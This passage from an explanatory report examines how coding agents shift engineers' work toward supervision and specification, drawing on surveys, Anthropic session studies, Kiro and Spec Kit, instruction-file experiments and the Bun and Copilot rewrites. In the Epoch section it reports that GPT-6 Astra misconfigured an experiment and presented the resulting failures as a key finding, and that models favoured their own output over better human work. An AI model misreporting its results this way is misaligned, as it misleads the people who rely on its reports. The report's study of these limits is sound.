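These results seem to contradict the finding that maintainers with free Copilot did less project management, which included reviewing. This is plausibly because the two kinds of study measure different effects. Maintainers on both sides of GitHub's cutoff were receiving code that other people had written with AI, so comparing them shows how a maintainer's work changes when she gets the tool herself, but not how it changes when all her contributors get it too.

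### Whether engineers do more architecture

Engineers who check more code could also be doing more architecture, as Hilton expects, but surveys so far provide little support for this. In the survey by Vella and Blincoe, the average rating for designing was almost exactly "about the same" in both rounds. However, the survey did not define "designing", so participants could have been thinking of anything from an architecture to the layout of a single screen.

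About a year later, between June and September 2026, Mali and colleagues surveyed 48 people (33 software engineers, 9 students and 6 researchers or educators). Respondents rated 26 statements about programming from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), once for working with AI and once for working without it. The table gives shortened versions of six statements and their average ratings.

| Statement | Without AI | With AI |
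|---|---|---|
| I control the code's design and architecture | 4.54 | 3.38 |
| I break large problems into parts before coding | 4.23 | 3.67 |
| I review other developers' pull requests | 3.92 | 3.25 |
| I lose track of what code is supposed to do | 2.85 | 3.73 |
| I switch between tasks in one session | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| I write large blocks of original code | 3.44 | 3.52 |

Respondents rated their control over design and architecture 1.17 points lower for work with AI, one of the largest changes in the survey. Thirty rated it lower and three rated it higher. Ratings for breaking problems into parts fell by a smaller 0.56 points, and that drop did not pass the researchers' strictest statistical test. Both results are evidence against the idea that engineers are simply moving up to architecture.

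The changes were larger among experienced programmers. Across all 26 statements, the 34 people with at least five years' experience rated working with AI 0.64 points lower on average, compared with 0.10 points lower for the 14 with less experience. The experienced group also reported larger drops in control over design and in breaking problems down. Senior engineers usually do most of the architecture, so if AI were freeing people to do more of it, they should be among the first to notice. However, 12 of the 14 less experienced respondents had programmed without AI for two years or less, so they had little to compare it with. Mali and colleagues also had not planned this comparison before collecting their data, and the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable for any single statement.

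One possible reason engineers feel less in control is that agents are making architectural decisions that engineers used to make, as Demirer, Horton and colleagues' model of neighboring steps would predict. Another is that engineers still make the main decisions but know the code less well, which would fit with them losing track of what the code is supposed to do. Experienced engineers may also remember working without AI too fondly.

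The survey can't separate these explanations. It also measures agreement with statements rather than how engineers spend their time, so an engineer could spend longer on architecture and still feel less in control of it.

The row about writing original code is a reason to be cautious about the method. On average, respondents said they did this about as much with AI as without it, which seems to conflict with the 82% who told Vella and Blincoe that they spent less time writing code. Individual answers varied widely, with 20 people giving a higher rating for working with AI and 16 a lower one. Some probably counted code that AI had written at their request as their own. The sample was also small and self-selected, and Mali and colleagues did not define "programming with AI", so respondents could have taken it to mean anything from autocomplete to a team of agents.

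The fall in reviewing other developers' pull requests is easier to explain. Nobody rated this statement higher for working with AI, and 18 people rated it lower. Engineers who check their own agent's output have less time for colleagues' code, and automated tools now do some of that reviewing, as they do at the company that doubled its output. Mali and colleagues suggest instead that engineers trust AI-written code more than code written by people.

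### Planning with an agent

The evidence that people most often interpret as a shift to planning comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, the tool its staff were using. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) draws on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them, and an analysis of 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025.

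Staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work, because they still had to guide the agent and check its work. Many described their job as managing agents, and one estimated that it had become at least 70% reviewing and revising code. Session records show that engineers let the agent do more on its own. In the average session, the longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of messages from the engineer fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

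In the interviews, staff consistently said they kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depend on taste or on knowing the organization. They also reported the smallest productivity gains for design and planning. But the share of sessions that involved designing or planning code rose from 1.0% in February to 9.9% in August.

The records only cover planning that people did with the agent, so that increase may not mean engineers are becoming planners. If an engineer works out the refund design in a meeting, on a whiteboard or in her head, the records don't include it. Suppose she plans for ten hours a week in both February and August. In February, she does all of it without Claude. In August, she spends one of those hours asking Claude to compare a queue with an immediate payment. Planning's share of her Claude Code use goes up, but she doesn't plan any more than before.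 She may even be deciding less, if she accepts the agent's recommendation without thinking it through.

The figures are also shares of sessions, so Anthropic notes that they can't show whether the total amount of any activity grew. It suggests that the model may have become better at complex tasks, or teams may have started using it for different things. Staff called the line between what they delegate and what they keep a "moving target" that shifts as models improve. So the tenfold increase supports the idea that agents are moving into planning at least as well as it supports the idea that engineers are.

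Anthropic could not tell what its staff did with the time they saved, but in its survey they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. This included interactive dashboards, documentation, exploratory experiments and small repairs that had never been worth the time. Such repairs made up about 9% of Claude Code tasks in August. Some of the saved time therefore seems to have gone into additional tasks, as it did at the company that doubled its output. Some staff also worried about losing skills they now practised less.

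This study has obvious biases. The respondents were not anonymous and worked for the company whose product they were judging, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply. Anthropic's engineers had early access to new models, so their experience in August 2025 may have resembled that of other engineers somewhat later, or it may have been unusual. Flattery is less likely to have distorted the session records than the survey answers, but the figure for planning is the hardest to interpret.

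### What the evidence adds up to

Engineers' work has clearly shifted toward instructing AI and checking its output, since sources with quite different weaknesses all show this change. Vella and Blincoe found it in the answers of engineers at many companies, and Anthropic found it in interviews with its own staff. He and colleagues found more pull requests per reviewer in the records they analyzed, but also found that checking can move to machines when there is too much for people to do. The number of hours engineers now spend on supervision is still unknown.

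The evidence for a move to architecture is weaker and mixed. Engineers rated their time on design as unchanged in 2025, and in 2026 they reported less control over it. Anthropic's staff said they kept the high-level design for themselves, but they also brought more of their planning to the agent. Some companies or senior engineers may still have shifted to architecture, and the studies with the best data on output did not measure design.

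Part of the difficulty is that instructing an agent can itself involve planning. An engineer who types "allow partial refunds within thirty days and send them through a queue" has made two product decisions and an architectural one. A survey would probably record this as prompting, or not record it at all. If she types only "add refunds", she has planned almost nothing. How much planning engineers now do therefore depends on what they put into their instructions.

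## Writing specifications instead of code

In spec-driven development, an engineer makes her decisions before the coding agent starts. The agent then works from a specification, a set of files that she has read and corrected. Two tools built for this are Spec Kit, a free toolkit that GitHub released in September 2025, and Kiro, Amazon's coding tool.

### From a request to a set of files

Both tools take an engineer through nearly the same steps. Suppose she wants to add refunds to the online shop.

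She starts with the requirements. According to Microsoft's training guide *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit*, she types a command and a short description of the feature. The agent expands this into a file of user stories, edge cases and acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished feature must meet. Kiro's *Concepts* gives each criterion a fixed pattern, "WHEN something happens, THE SYSTEM SHALL do something." One of hers might be "WHEN a customer returns an item within thirty days, THE SYSTEM SHALL refund the price of that item."

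Next, she names the technologies and constraints that matter to her, and the agent writes a design document, or technical plan, that would specify whether refunds go through a queue. The agent breaks the plan into a list of tasks small enough to build and test one at a time. Spec Kit can then compare the files and flag gaps, such as an audit log that is in the requirements but not in the plan.

The agent writes code only after that. According to Kiro's *Specs*, the tool works out which tasks depend on others and runs the independent ones at the same time. The engineer reviews the changes task by task.

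The last step is to check the code against the specification. Kiro's *Correctness with Property-based tests* describes a way to automate part of this. An ordinary test tries one case, such as a $40 refund on a $100 order. A property-based test checks a general rule, such as "refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid", against hundreds or thousands of randomly generated cases. Kiro derives such rules from the requirements but leaves the tests optional by default.

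In this routine, the engineer writes little of the specification. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) says, "The AI generates the artifacts; you ensure they're right." Kiro also has a quick mode that produces all three files without stopping for approval. The work that is supposed to replace coding is therefore mostly describing a goal and reviewing documents, which is closer to the supervision engineers already report than to planning from scratch.

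GitHub argues that writing specifications works better than vague prompting but offers no measurements. The evidence that vague prompts do harm is better. When Larbi and colleagues made clear prompts ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the rate of correct first attempts fell by 20 to 40%, according to Kiro's *Requirements analysis*. That supports writing clearer instructions, but not necessarily three files of specifications.

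### How a customer gets two refunds

Suppose the engineer skips all this and types only "add refunds". The agent's code sends a request to the payment company and tries again if it gets no answer. A customer who paid $100 for an order then returns a $40 lamp.

| Step | The shop's program | The payment company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests a $40 refund | Sends the customer $40 |
| 2 | Waits for a reply | Replies, but the connection drops and the reply never arrives |
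| 3 | Gives up after 30 seconds (a timeout) | Has a completed refund on its books |
| 4 | Sends the request again | Treats it as a new refund and sends another $40 |
| 5 | Receives a reply and records one refund of $40 | Has paid out $80 |

After a timeout, the program can't tell whether its refund request was lost, in which case no money has moved, or only the reply was. If it never retries, some customers get no refund, and if it always retries, some get two. Payment companies commonly reject refunds that add up to more than the original payment. That would stop a second full refund, but not two partial refunds totaling $80 on a $100 payment. The shop's own records look correct, so the error may stay hidden until someone compares them with the payment company's.

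One more line in the requirements would have covered this: "IF the payment company does not confirm a refund in time, THEN THE SYSTEM SHALL try again without paying that refund more than once." Kiro recommends that requirements describe behavior, not how to achieve it, so the method belongs in the design document. The method here is an idempotency key, an identifying number that lets the payment company recognize a repeated request. The program has to save the key before the first attempt and send the same one every time.

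It is easy to write a line of a specification that looks right but is wrong. Kiro's examples of what people in a field know but rarely write down include the rule that nobody can refund a payment that has already been refunded. In this shop, that rule would stop the double refund, but it would also block a refund for a customer who returns a second item from the same purchase a week later. The agent's code can also cause repeated refunds if it creates a new number for each attempt, because the payment company then pays every one.

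Testing may not reveal the mistake. Programmers usually replace the payment company with a stand-in during tests, and if the stand-in always replies, every refund goes out once and the tests pass. The bug appears only if the stand-in issues the refund and then doesn't reply, and someone has to think to test that case. Kiro's documentation says that requirements that depend heavily on outside services are harder to turn into property-based tests.

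The tools help engineers notice the gap. One of the example Spec Kit questions in Microsoft's guide is what should happen if an upload loses its connection. Kiro's *Analyze Requirements* describes a similar search for failure modes missing from the requirements. But an engineer asked the same question about refunds might well answer "try again", which sounds sensible and would cause the double payment. A capable agent may add the refund number unprompted, since it is a standard remedy, but the engineer would still need to know about the problem to check that it had been added.

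So the tools can reduce how often an engineer has to think of the question herself, but to judge the answer she needs to know how such code fails. *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026), a position paper without data of its own, similarly describes the scarce skill as writing a specification precise enough for an agent and then spotting output that is plausible but wrong.

### Dijkstra's objection

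The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought that instructing machines in ordinary language was a mistake in principle. In a short 1978 note, *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, he attacked the assumption that formal languages are a burden and that machines could remove it by understanding English. A formal notation allows only statements that obey a few simple rules, so it excludes a lot of nonsense that people write in ordinary language without noticing. He pointed to mathematics, which advanced slowly while people wrote it in words and much faster once they had symbols. On this view, programming in English makes the programmer's job harder, because she has to be exact in a language that makes inexactness hard to notice. For example, "refund the customer once" could mean once per order, once per item or once per request.

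One reply to Dijkstra is that he was considering a machine that simply obeys a text, whereas an agent can read the existing code, run tests and ask questions. If the shop's code already gives every payment a number, the agent will probably do the same for refunds. If a test fails, the agent can correct its misreading of the specification.

Kiro has a feature that automatically asks engineers about ambiguous requirements, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in May. A language model translates each requirement into formal logic several times, and a solver, a program that reasons mathematically about logical statements, checks whether the translations mean the same thing. If they fall into two or more clear readings, Kiro treats the requirement as ambiguous and asks the engineer a question with two possible answers. For "remove the record", she has to choose between erasing the record and hiding it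 from users.

The solver also finds contradictions between rules. In one of Kiro's examples, one rule requires the shop to fulfill every submitted order if the goods are in stock, and another forbids fulfilling an order that has been canceled and refunded. Each rule is reasonable alone, but no program can satisfy both if a customer resubmits a canceled order.

This is a good answer to Dijkstra, but it also supports part of his argument, since Kiro finds the ambiguity by translating English into the kind of notation he recommended. Kiro reports that language models are good at formalizing stated requirements, but that extracting unstated knowledge of the field needs more work. Agents working from an ordinary prompt may not ask about missing requirements. Kiro cites a study by Yang and colleagues in which models silently filled the gaps in their instructions, and in which incomplete prompts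 were about twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording.

### Instruction files

A specification covers one feature. Engineers put instructions that apply to every task in files such as AGENTS.md or Claude Code's equivalent, CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads automatically at the start of each session. These files typically describe the project, its conventions and the commands for building and testing it. A skill is a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which contains instructions for one kind of task. The agent first loads only the skill's name and description, then the rest when a task seems to match. The shop could put its rule about refund numbers in a skill for changing payment code, so engineers wouldn't have to remember it.

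Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 others build an application. The developers put some of their planning into files that the agent reads automatically, but teams rarely checked whether the files were any good. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers and counted updating reusable material like this as one of the seven stages of supervising an agent.

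These files often break the advice on how to write them. In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) examined one SKILL.md file from each of 238 popular public projects. They collected 26 recommendations from 29 online guides and counted each violation as a "skill smell", after "code smells", the programmer's term for signs of poor code. All but one file had at least one smell, and the average was 10.5. About 94% had nothing to discourage the agent from talking itself out of a required step, 77% gave it no way to ask a person for help, and 69% had no step for checking the result. Later versions of the files rarely fixed these problems.

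The count comes from an automatic detector with a precision of 0.79, so roughly a fifth of its reports may be false. But when two of the researchers labeled 53 files by hand, they found the most common problem in 52, so the headline figure is probably sound. It is less clear whether the problems matter, because Hong and colleagues checked whether the files followed online advice and did not test whether agents did worse when they didn't. Most of the problems are things missing from a file, and adding all of them would make it much longer.

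### Whether the files improve results

Several experiments in 2026 ran agents on the same tasks with and without instruction files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 established tasks from popular projects and 138 new ones from projects whose developers had written such a file. Model-generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% or more, because agents followed the instructions and so explored and tested more. Summaries of the project's layout did not help agents find the right code sooner.

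Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran newer models on 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs without the project's AGENTS.md and 56% with it, while Codex passed 59% without and 57% with. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect, since Khatri's simulation showed it would miss a 30-point difference more than 40% of the time. Khatri also looked at the runs that nearly succeeded and found that the agents lacked engineering skill, and that no fact about the project would have helped. In one case, the right solution renewed a login token before it expired, but the agent's solution waited for a failure and then tried again.

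A warning in one project's AGENTS.md file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes did change how an agent worked. Across only five tasks, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task with the file and 3.7 times without it, and finished about a quarter sooner with the file.

Skills have done better, at least when people wrote them carefully. In *SkillsBench* (2026), curated skills raised the success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points, depending on the agent. Skills that the agents wrote beforehand lowered it by 8 to 12 points. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested 98 public skills on software engineering tasks, with effects ranging from a 17.7-point gain to a 17-point loss. The few helpful ones supplied a procedure that the agent would otherwise have skipped. The harmful ones led it to copy their templates even where the task's instructions differed.

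These results are consistent with each other if a file helps only when it adds something the agent would not find or do by itself. An agent can read a project's layout from the code, so describing the layout mostly adds extra text, but finding out that a test suite is slow takes the agent a long time. Writing a good file therefore takes the same knowledge as writing the missing refund line.

However, engineers may not keep this work for long. *Skill∞* (2026), a method that improves skills automatically, reached a 60.7% success rate on SkillsBench tasks in October, compared with 56.4% with human-curated skills and 45.5% without skills.

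### A product without hand-written code

The most detailed account of engineers who only write instructions is OpenAI's *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026). It describes a team that started with an empty project in late August 2025 and banned writing code by hand. Five months later, Codex had written about a million lines, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers, later seven, had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of people inside OpenAI had used the product. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

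Progress was slow at first because the agent lacked the tools and structure it needed. The engineers broke large goals into smaller pieces and, whenever the agent failed, asked what was missing and had Codex build it. Human testing had become the bottleneck, so they let the agent start its own copy of the application, operate it through a browser and search its logs. They also set priorities, turned users' feedback into acceptance criteria and checked the results. Agents took over almost all pull request reviews.

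The team put much of its effort into architecture, and did so early. It divided the application into fixed layers and set up automatic checks to reject code that reached across them in the wrong direction. Lopopolo says companies usually postpone such strictness until they have hundreds of engineers. This is the clearest support so far for Hilton's forecast that developers will build the guardrails that shape code.

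The account also describes work other than planning. Codex copied patterns it found in the project, including bad ones, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up the code. The engineers then wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents regularly check for violations and propose fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute.

Apart from the Fridays, Lopopolo gives no figures for how the engineers divided their time. The estimate of a tenth is the team's own, and OpenAI sells Codex. The product was an internal test version, where a mistake does less harm than in a shop that handles money. Lopopolo acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether the architecture of such a system will stay coherent over years.

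### Drift and length

A specification stops being useful when it no longer matches the code. Suppose the refund feature fails and an engineer fixes it by changing the code directly. The specification still describes the old behavior, so the next agent to work from it may restore the bug. CASE diagrams went out of date in the same way. Microsoft's guide recommends changing the specification first and then regenerating everything derived from it, which works only if people do this even when they are in a hurry.

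OpenAI's team ran into this with its instruction file. It first put everything into one large AGENTS.md, which filled up with outdated rules that the agent could not tell from current ones. The file also crowded out the task. The team replaced it with about 100 lines that point to separate documents, added automatic checks that these are up to date, and set an agent to look for documents that no longer match the code. Lopopolo's account is evidence that drift happens and that a team can manage it with effort, but it covers one project and doesn't measure how much drift remained.

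The other problem is length. Kiro considers a specification complete when it covers the system's behavior for every combination of inputs. Such a specification would contain every decision the program makes, and it would be about as long as the program and harder to check. In Kiro's example, a requirement for deleting a property listing grew from five acceptance criteria to eight after one round of refinement, before any design or task list was written. At the company that doubled its output, the median pull request changed 61 lines, so for many changes the three specification files could easily be longer than the code. GitHub admits that reading long blocks of text can be tedious.

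Kiro's suggested remedy is to skip the deeper analysis for small or well-understood features. An engineer who does this has to choose which decisions to write down and which to leave to the agent. For refunds, the line about lost replies is worth writing and the wording of the confirmation email probably isn't, but she can only make that choice if she already knows that lost replies can cost the shop money.

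## How planning decisions are divided between engineers and agents

Surveys are a poor way to find out who makes planning decisions, because an engineer who makes one while typing a prompt may remember only the prompting. Session transcripts at least preserve what the engineer typed. Anthropic had a model go through roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people and work out who had made each decision.

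### Counting decisions

The model works as a classifier, labeling text according to fixed instructions. It lists every meaningful decision in a transcript, sorts each one as planning or execution, and assigns it to the user or to Claude. Each session gets two numbers, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

The refund feature involved four product decisions, two architectural decisions and three execution decisions. If architecture counts as planning, six of the nine are planning decisions. Suppose the engineer asks for partial refunds, a thirty-day limit, staff approval above $200 and a queue to send the refunds through, and leaves the rest to the agent. She has made four of the six planning decisions (67%) and none of the execution decisions.

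That is close to Anthropic's average for planning. People made about 70% of planning decisions and 20% of execution decisions. Anthropic summarizes this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how, but its planning category includes the choice of approach, which is a decision about how. The agent also made almost a third of the planning decisions.

These percentages count each decision once, regardless of its consequences. The engineer can change the thirty-day limit in a minute, while the queue affects the emails, the accounts and the customer-service screen. A bigger problem is that the classifier may miss decisions nobody mentions. If the agent writes code that allows only full refunds and the subject never comes up, it has made a product decision that the classifier could detect only in the code. If the classifier often misses such decisions, the agent's real share of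 planning is higher than 30%.

How long the agent works between prompts also varies with who makes the decisions. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. An engineer who chooses the files and commands herself has to step in more often. But people may hand over planning mainly on long, routine jobs, so the difference doesn't show that handing over the plan causes longer runs.

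The 70% figure also covers sessions run by lawyers, managers and scientists, not just software engineers. Only 56% of the sessions mainly involved writing, fixing or testing code or directing other agents. Another 17% were for operating software, 14% for planning or exploring, and 13% for analysis or prose.

The exclusions probably matter more. Anthropic left out sessions with nobody at the keyboard, all use through other companies' code editors, and all use through the kits developers use to build Claude Code into their own programs. If a script starts an agent whenever a test fails, no person makes any decisions during the run. Including such runs would lower people's share of planning, perhaps by a lot.

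Anthropic was also judging its own product with its own model. Automatic usage records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions the classifiers labeled as creating or modifying code, but those records can't be used to check who made each decision. The classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, and Anthropic says many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to be treated as correct. The 70% is therefore a rough estimate, though it would have to be very wrong to change the finding that people make far more of the planning decisions than of the execution decisions in supervised sessions.

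### What expertise adds

How well agents do still depends on who is instructing them, which suggests they can't yet plan as well as people. Novices at a task had verified successes about half as often as more knowledgeable users. The difference was larger in sessions where something went wrong, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing. In those sessions, novices had verified successes 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices also gave up without producing any code in 19% of them, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic thinks experts get into trouble on harder problems than novices do, so these figures may understate the experts' advantage.

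Experts also get more work out of each prompt. In a typical expert session, a prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Most of this gap seems to come from experts doing different work. When Anthropic adjusted for the kind of task, its value, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale added 9% to the actions and 13% to the output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that comes to about 40% more actions and 60% more output, compared with 140% and 430% before the adjustment.

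The link between expertise and success is partly circular. The classifier rates expertise by how precisely the user frames her instructions, what she asks Claude to check, and whether she corrects Claude or Claude corrects her. These are largely planning and checking, so Anthropic has shown that sessions go better when the user plans and checks well. This is useful evidence that human planning improves the result, but weaker evidence about how much knowledge a person needs.

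Occupation made less difference. Among sessions that changed code, the five-point gap in verified success between software workers and everyone else stayed the same over the seven months, although both groups improved. Managers did slightly better than software workers, which may be because they are good at delegating or just because they are more likely to type a confirmation when they get what they asked for, which the classifier counts as evidence of success.

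Anthropic suggests watching whether expertise becomes less of an advantage, which would mean models have started to supply the judgment that users now bring. The data end in April 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5 and its successors, so the advantage may already be smaller.

### Approving a plan

Many of the planning decisions that people make with an agent are probably approvals of a plan the agent wrote. In the planning mode of a tool such as Claude Code, the agent reads the relevant code, may ask a few questions, and writes a plan. The engineer can accept it, ask for changes or start again, and the agent edits files only after she accepts. The share of planning that Anthropic's staff did with Claude rose sharply during 2025.

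If an engineer asks an agent to "add refunds", the agent might plan to call the payment company from the order page, save the refunded amount on the order and email the customer. These reasonable-sounding steps include two architectural decisions, to move the money immediately instead of through a queue and to keep the refund record inside the order. If the order has room for only one refunded amount, a second partial refund will overwrite the first. The plan also leaves out two product decisions, the time limit for refunds and who has to approve them. An engineer who accepts the plan agrees to the architectural decisions and lets the agent settle the product decisions by default.

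Approving a plan can reasonably be considered planning. Senior engineers have always reviewed designs drafted by junior colleagues, and companies treat that as some of their most skilled work. An engineer who reviews an agent's plan can reject it, and she is responsible for the result. Judging a plan well can also take more knowledge than writing one, because the reviewer has to know what usually goes wrong.

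One argument against relying on an agent's plan is that it shows the engineer the options the agent chose but not those it never considered. Seeing a proposal first can also narrow her own ideas. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith described experiments in which engineers designed simple objects, such as a spill-proof coffee cup. Those who first saw an example design included more of its features in their own designs than the others did, even flaws the instructions had told them to avoid. Psychologists call this design fixation.

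Those engineers still had to produce a design of their own. An engineer who only has to accept a plan has less reason to think of alternatives, so the effect could be stronger. It could also be weaker, because a reviewer who knows that the plan came from an agent may look for mistakes. Researchers could test this directly by putting a flaw into the refund plan, such as the single amount on the order, and asking half of the engineers to sketch their own design before reading it. If those who sketched first catch the flaw much more often, approving a plan is a poor substitute for making one.

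Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to count approval as planning if the engineer would have noticed a bad plan. Whether she would notice depends on what she knows and how long she spends reading. Anthropic's 70% could therefore include many decisions the person had little influence on, depending on how the classifier treats a simple "yes".

### How well agents plan

Software planning is hard to score because a decision's results may take months to appear and nobody builds the alternative. AI research is easier to test and involves similar choices, since researchers must also choose between approaches on a limited budget.

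*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates choosing experiments from coding them. The model being tested acts as a researcher. It receives a problem, such as training a small language model, and describes an experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The researcher then chooses another experiment, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing on a single AI chip or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the researcher's job with the same coding agent and budget. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best human attempt on each task became the standard for comparison.

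The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, most of it salary.

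Models are quickly getting better at reaching a good result with less computing. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has improved much more slowly, doubling about every 15 months with no recent acceleration.

Opus 5.5 scored well on one kind of planning, which is choosing an approach when someone else has set the goal and provided a way to measure success. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that they did not test choosing which problem to work on, and that their tasks give quick, clear feedback, since scoring usually takes less than ten minutes.

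To find out how much this clear feedback helps, they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the scoring method. Still, the drops suggest that much of an agent's skill at choosing an approach depends on a person having already decided what counts as done.

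The models rarely had original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 submissions, and none contained a part that didn't already exist in published research. None of the human experts' submissions did either, so this isn't evidence that only people can have original ideas. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, 20% followed an existing recipe, and 8% modified a method.

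The experts were better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first ran the same experiment several times to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Epoch AI got less favorable results when it tested models on its own work. It gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in that October round, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of Epoch's requirements for an employee. It also stresses that the work on every task would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it.

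Models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, and Epoch now uses Fable 5.1 to make some of its basic charts.

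Hong graded the November round by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful about having one agent approve another's plan.

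If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in about a month. Epoch's requirements vary in difficulty, so the remaining 18 points could be gained just as quickly or could be the hardest to gain.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports Epoch's finding about research directions. It compares more than 90,000 research proposals by agents with what human researchers in the same four areas chose to work on. The agents fell well short of the human communities, and generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. They found the general directions that people were pursuing more easily than the specific approaches. However, the comparison rewards agreement with human researchers, so an agent would get no credit for a good idea that nobody else was pursuing.

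Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best model beats experts at designing experiments, while Epoch found that models design them badly. Feedback is one plausible explanation for this apparent conflict. In TasteVal, a bad choice produces a bad score within minutes, and the model can try something else. When GPT-6 Astra misconfigured its pilot experiment, it had no score to show that something was wrong, so it mistook the error for a discovery.

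Architecture is more like the second case. A shop that stores a single refunded amount on each order won't notice a problem until a customer returns a second item, perhaps months later. None of these tests covers decisions like that, so a high score on TasteVal is weak evidence that agents can choose a good architecture.

### Two large rewrites

Two projects from 2026 come closer to real software planning. Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. In May, its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate it from the Zig programming language to Rust. GitHub translated the program that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust.

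Sumner's account (Bun, 2026) is unusually detailed about who decided what. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, so Sumner was describing his own employer's model. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Similarly, GitHub sells Copilot, the tool it used.

| Question | Bun | Copilot runtime |
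|---|---|---|
| Why rewrite it now? | To stop memory bugs from recurring | Agents had made it affordable |
| All at once or in stages? | All at once | In stages, through 128 pull requests |
| How long did it take? | 11 days until merging | About 14.5 weeks |
| Who or what checked the code? | The existing tests and other Claude agents | Automated tests and human reviewers |
| What did the AI cost? | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
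| How long would it have taken by hand? | About a year for three engineers | A year or two for a whole team |

The last row gives the estimates of the people who ran the projects.

Sumner favored rewriting everything at once because he thought an incremental rewrite would fill the project with temporary code, and doing it all at once had worked better in an earlier port. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes how GitHub instead kept releasing new versions of Copilot throughout its rewrite, so the old and new code had to work together. Both approaches are reasonable, and each company has to choose based on how long its users can wait for new features and how much damage a single bad release would do.

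Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) quotes Toub as saying the project was "completed primarily by a single developer" while the rest of the team kept extending the product. The average pull request would have contained more than 6,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, about a year of work, to read 800,000 lines. So either several colleagues spent much of the project's 14.5 weeks reviewing code, or the tests did most of the checking.

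Sumner writes that there were only two big questions, whether to port Bun all at once and how, and that "Everything else is tactics." On the second, he chose to keep the existing architecture and have the Rust code resemble the Zig code line by line, leaving improvements until after the next release. He also decided that the port would be done only when all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, passed on every operating system, with none skipped or deleted.

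Claude made or drafted many of the decisions below that level, including some important ones. Sumner spent about three hours discussing how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Claude then went through every file and proposed how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Other Claude agents checked the proposals, and Sumner read over the results. Memory bugs were the reason for the rewrite, so these were among its most important decisions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the instructions as making sense to a Rust expert, so somebody without that background could have accepted the guide but not judged it.

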